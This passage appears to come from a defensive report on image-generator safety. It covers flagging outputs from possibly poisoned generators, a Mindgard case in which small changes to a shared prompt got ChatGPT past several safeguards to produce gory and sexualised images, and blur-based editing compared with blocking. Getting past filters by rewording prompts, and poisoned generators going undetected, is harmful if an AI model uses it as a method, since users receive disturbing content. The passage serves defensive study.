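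A large service would have to automate the comparison. People create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image tools, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. At the assumed flag rate of 0.5%, that would mean 15 million flags a week.

### Disturbing pictures without an attacker

A high flag rate doesn't prove that someone poisoned a generator. In June 2026 the BBC reported, in an article republished by MyJoyOnline, that an innocent-looking prompt made ChatGPT produce gory and sexualised pictures. Mindgard had created the prompt by slightly altering one that people were sharing for fun. It didn't specify a subject, but one picture showed a dead young woman covered in blood, and another showed a frightened woman tied up and gagged.

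These pictures got past several layers of safeguards. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but Mindgard said further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures.

The BBC didn't publish the prompt. *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (Gangwar, 2026) describes one that was circulating at about the same time. It asks a chatbot to restore an attached photo when there is no photo to restore. Gangwar got unsettling pictures from ChatGPT by attaching a blank image and from Gemini by attaching nothing. But the prompt also includes an apology for the photo's "extremely strange" content, which makes it less neutral than "a photo of a cat" and may have encouraged strange results.

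Neither case shows signs of poisoning. An operator who looked only at flags could mistake this kind of fault for a backdoor, because one harmless-looking prompt keeps producing disturbing pictures. Running the prompt on the developer's official version would help distinguish the two. If the official version behaves normally, the operator's copy may have been altered, and replacing it should help. If both versions behave badly, the fault probably came from the developer, and another copy of the same model won't fix it.

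### Editing instead of blocking

Some systems try to remove the harmful part of a picture and deliver the rest. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first compares the prompt with examples of harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt seems harmful, the system generates a picture and divides the compressed version of it into patches. It adds noise to each patch in turn and measures how much this reduces the picture's similarity to the harmful concept. The harm is probably in the patches where noise reduces the similarity most, so the system blurs those areas before showing the picture.

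On four sets of prompts likely to produce nudity, the editing method removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in an unprotected generator's pictures, while an image-based safety filter removed 71% to 75%. Both results depend on NudeNet, which misses some exposed body parts.

This version of the method wouldn't help the victim of a poisoned generator, because editing starts only if the prompt seems harmful. An operator could instead start editing when an output checker flags the image, and use the concept the checker matched to find the harmful area. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

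Editing an image instead of blocking it would work best when the harm occupies a small area. If a poisoned generator adds a swastika to a backpack, blurring the symbol leaves a usable picture, but when it replaces a cat with a hateful meme, removing the meme leaves nothing the user wanted, so a block is simpler. Editing also makes false alarms less annoying, since a family photo with a blurred patch is usually better than a black square. A user who gets an acceptable picture also has no reason to keep trying, which gives the checker fewer chances to miss a harmful one.

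A system can also change a request instead of blocking it. *A Safety Report*, a January 2026 evaluation of models from several companies, found that Nano Banana Pro tends to alter harmful prompts to produce safer pictures. Seedream 4.5 tends to block them, but its pictures can be highly disturbing when a prompt gets past the filters. On one benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that altering prompts works better than blocking. Altering prompts also wouldn't help when an innocent prompt produces a harmful picture.

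Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers learn from a block where a filter's limits are, which helps them find a way around it. Editing the image instead gives them less feedback, but that is much less useful against a poisoner than against a jailbreaker. The operator still needs the information a block would have provided. If the system edits the pictures and nobody logs the edits, a poisoned generator could stay in use for months undetected.
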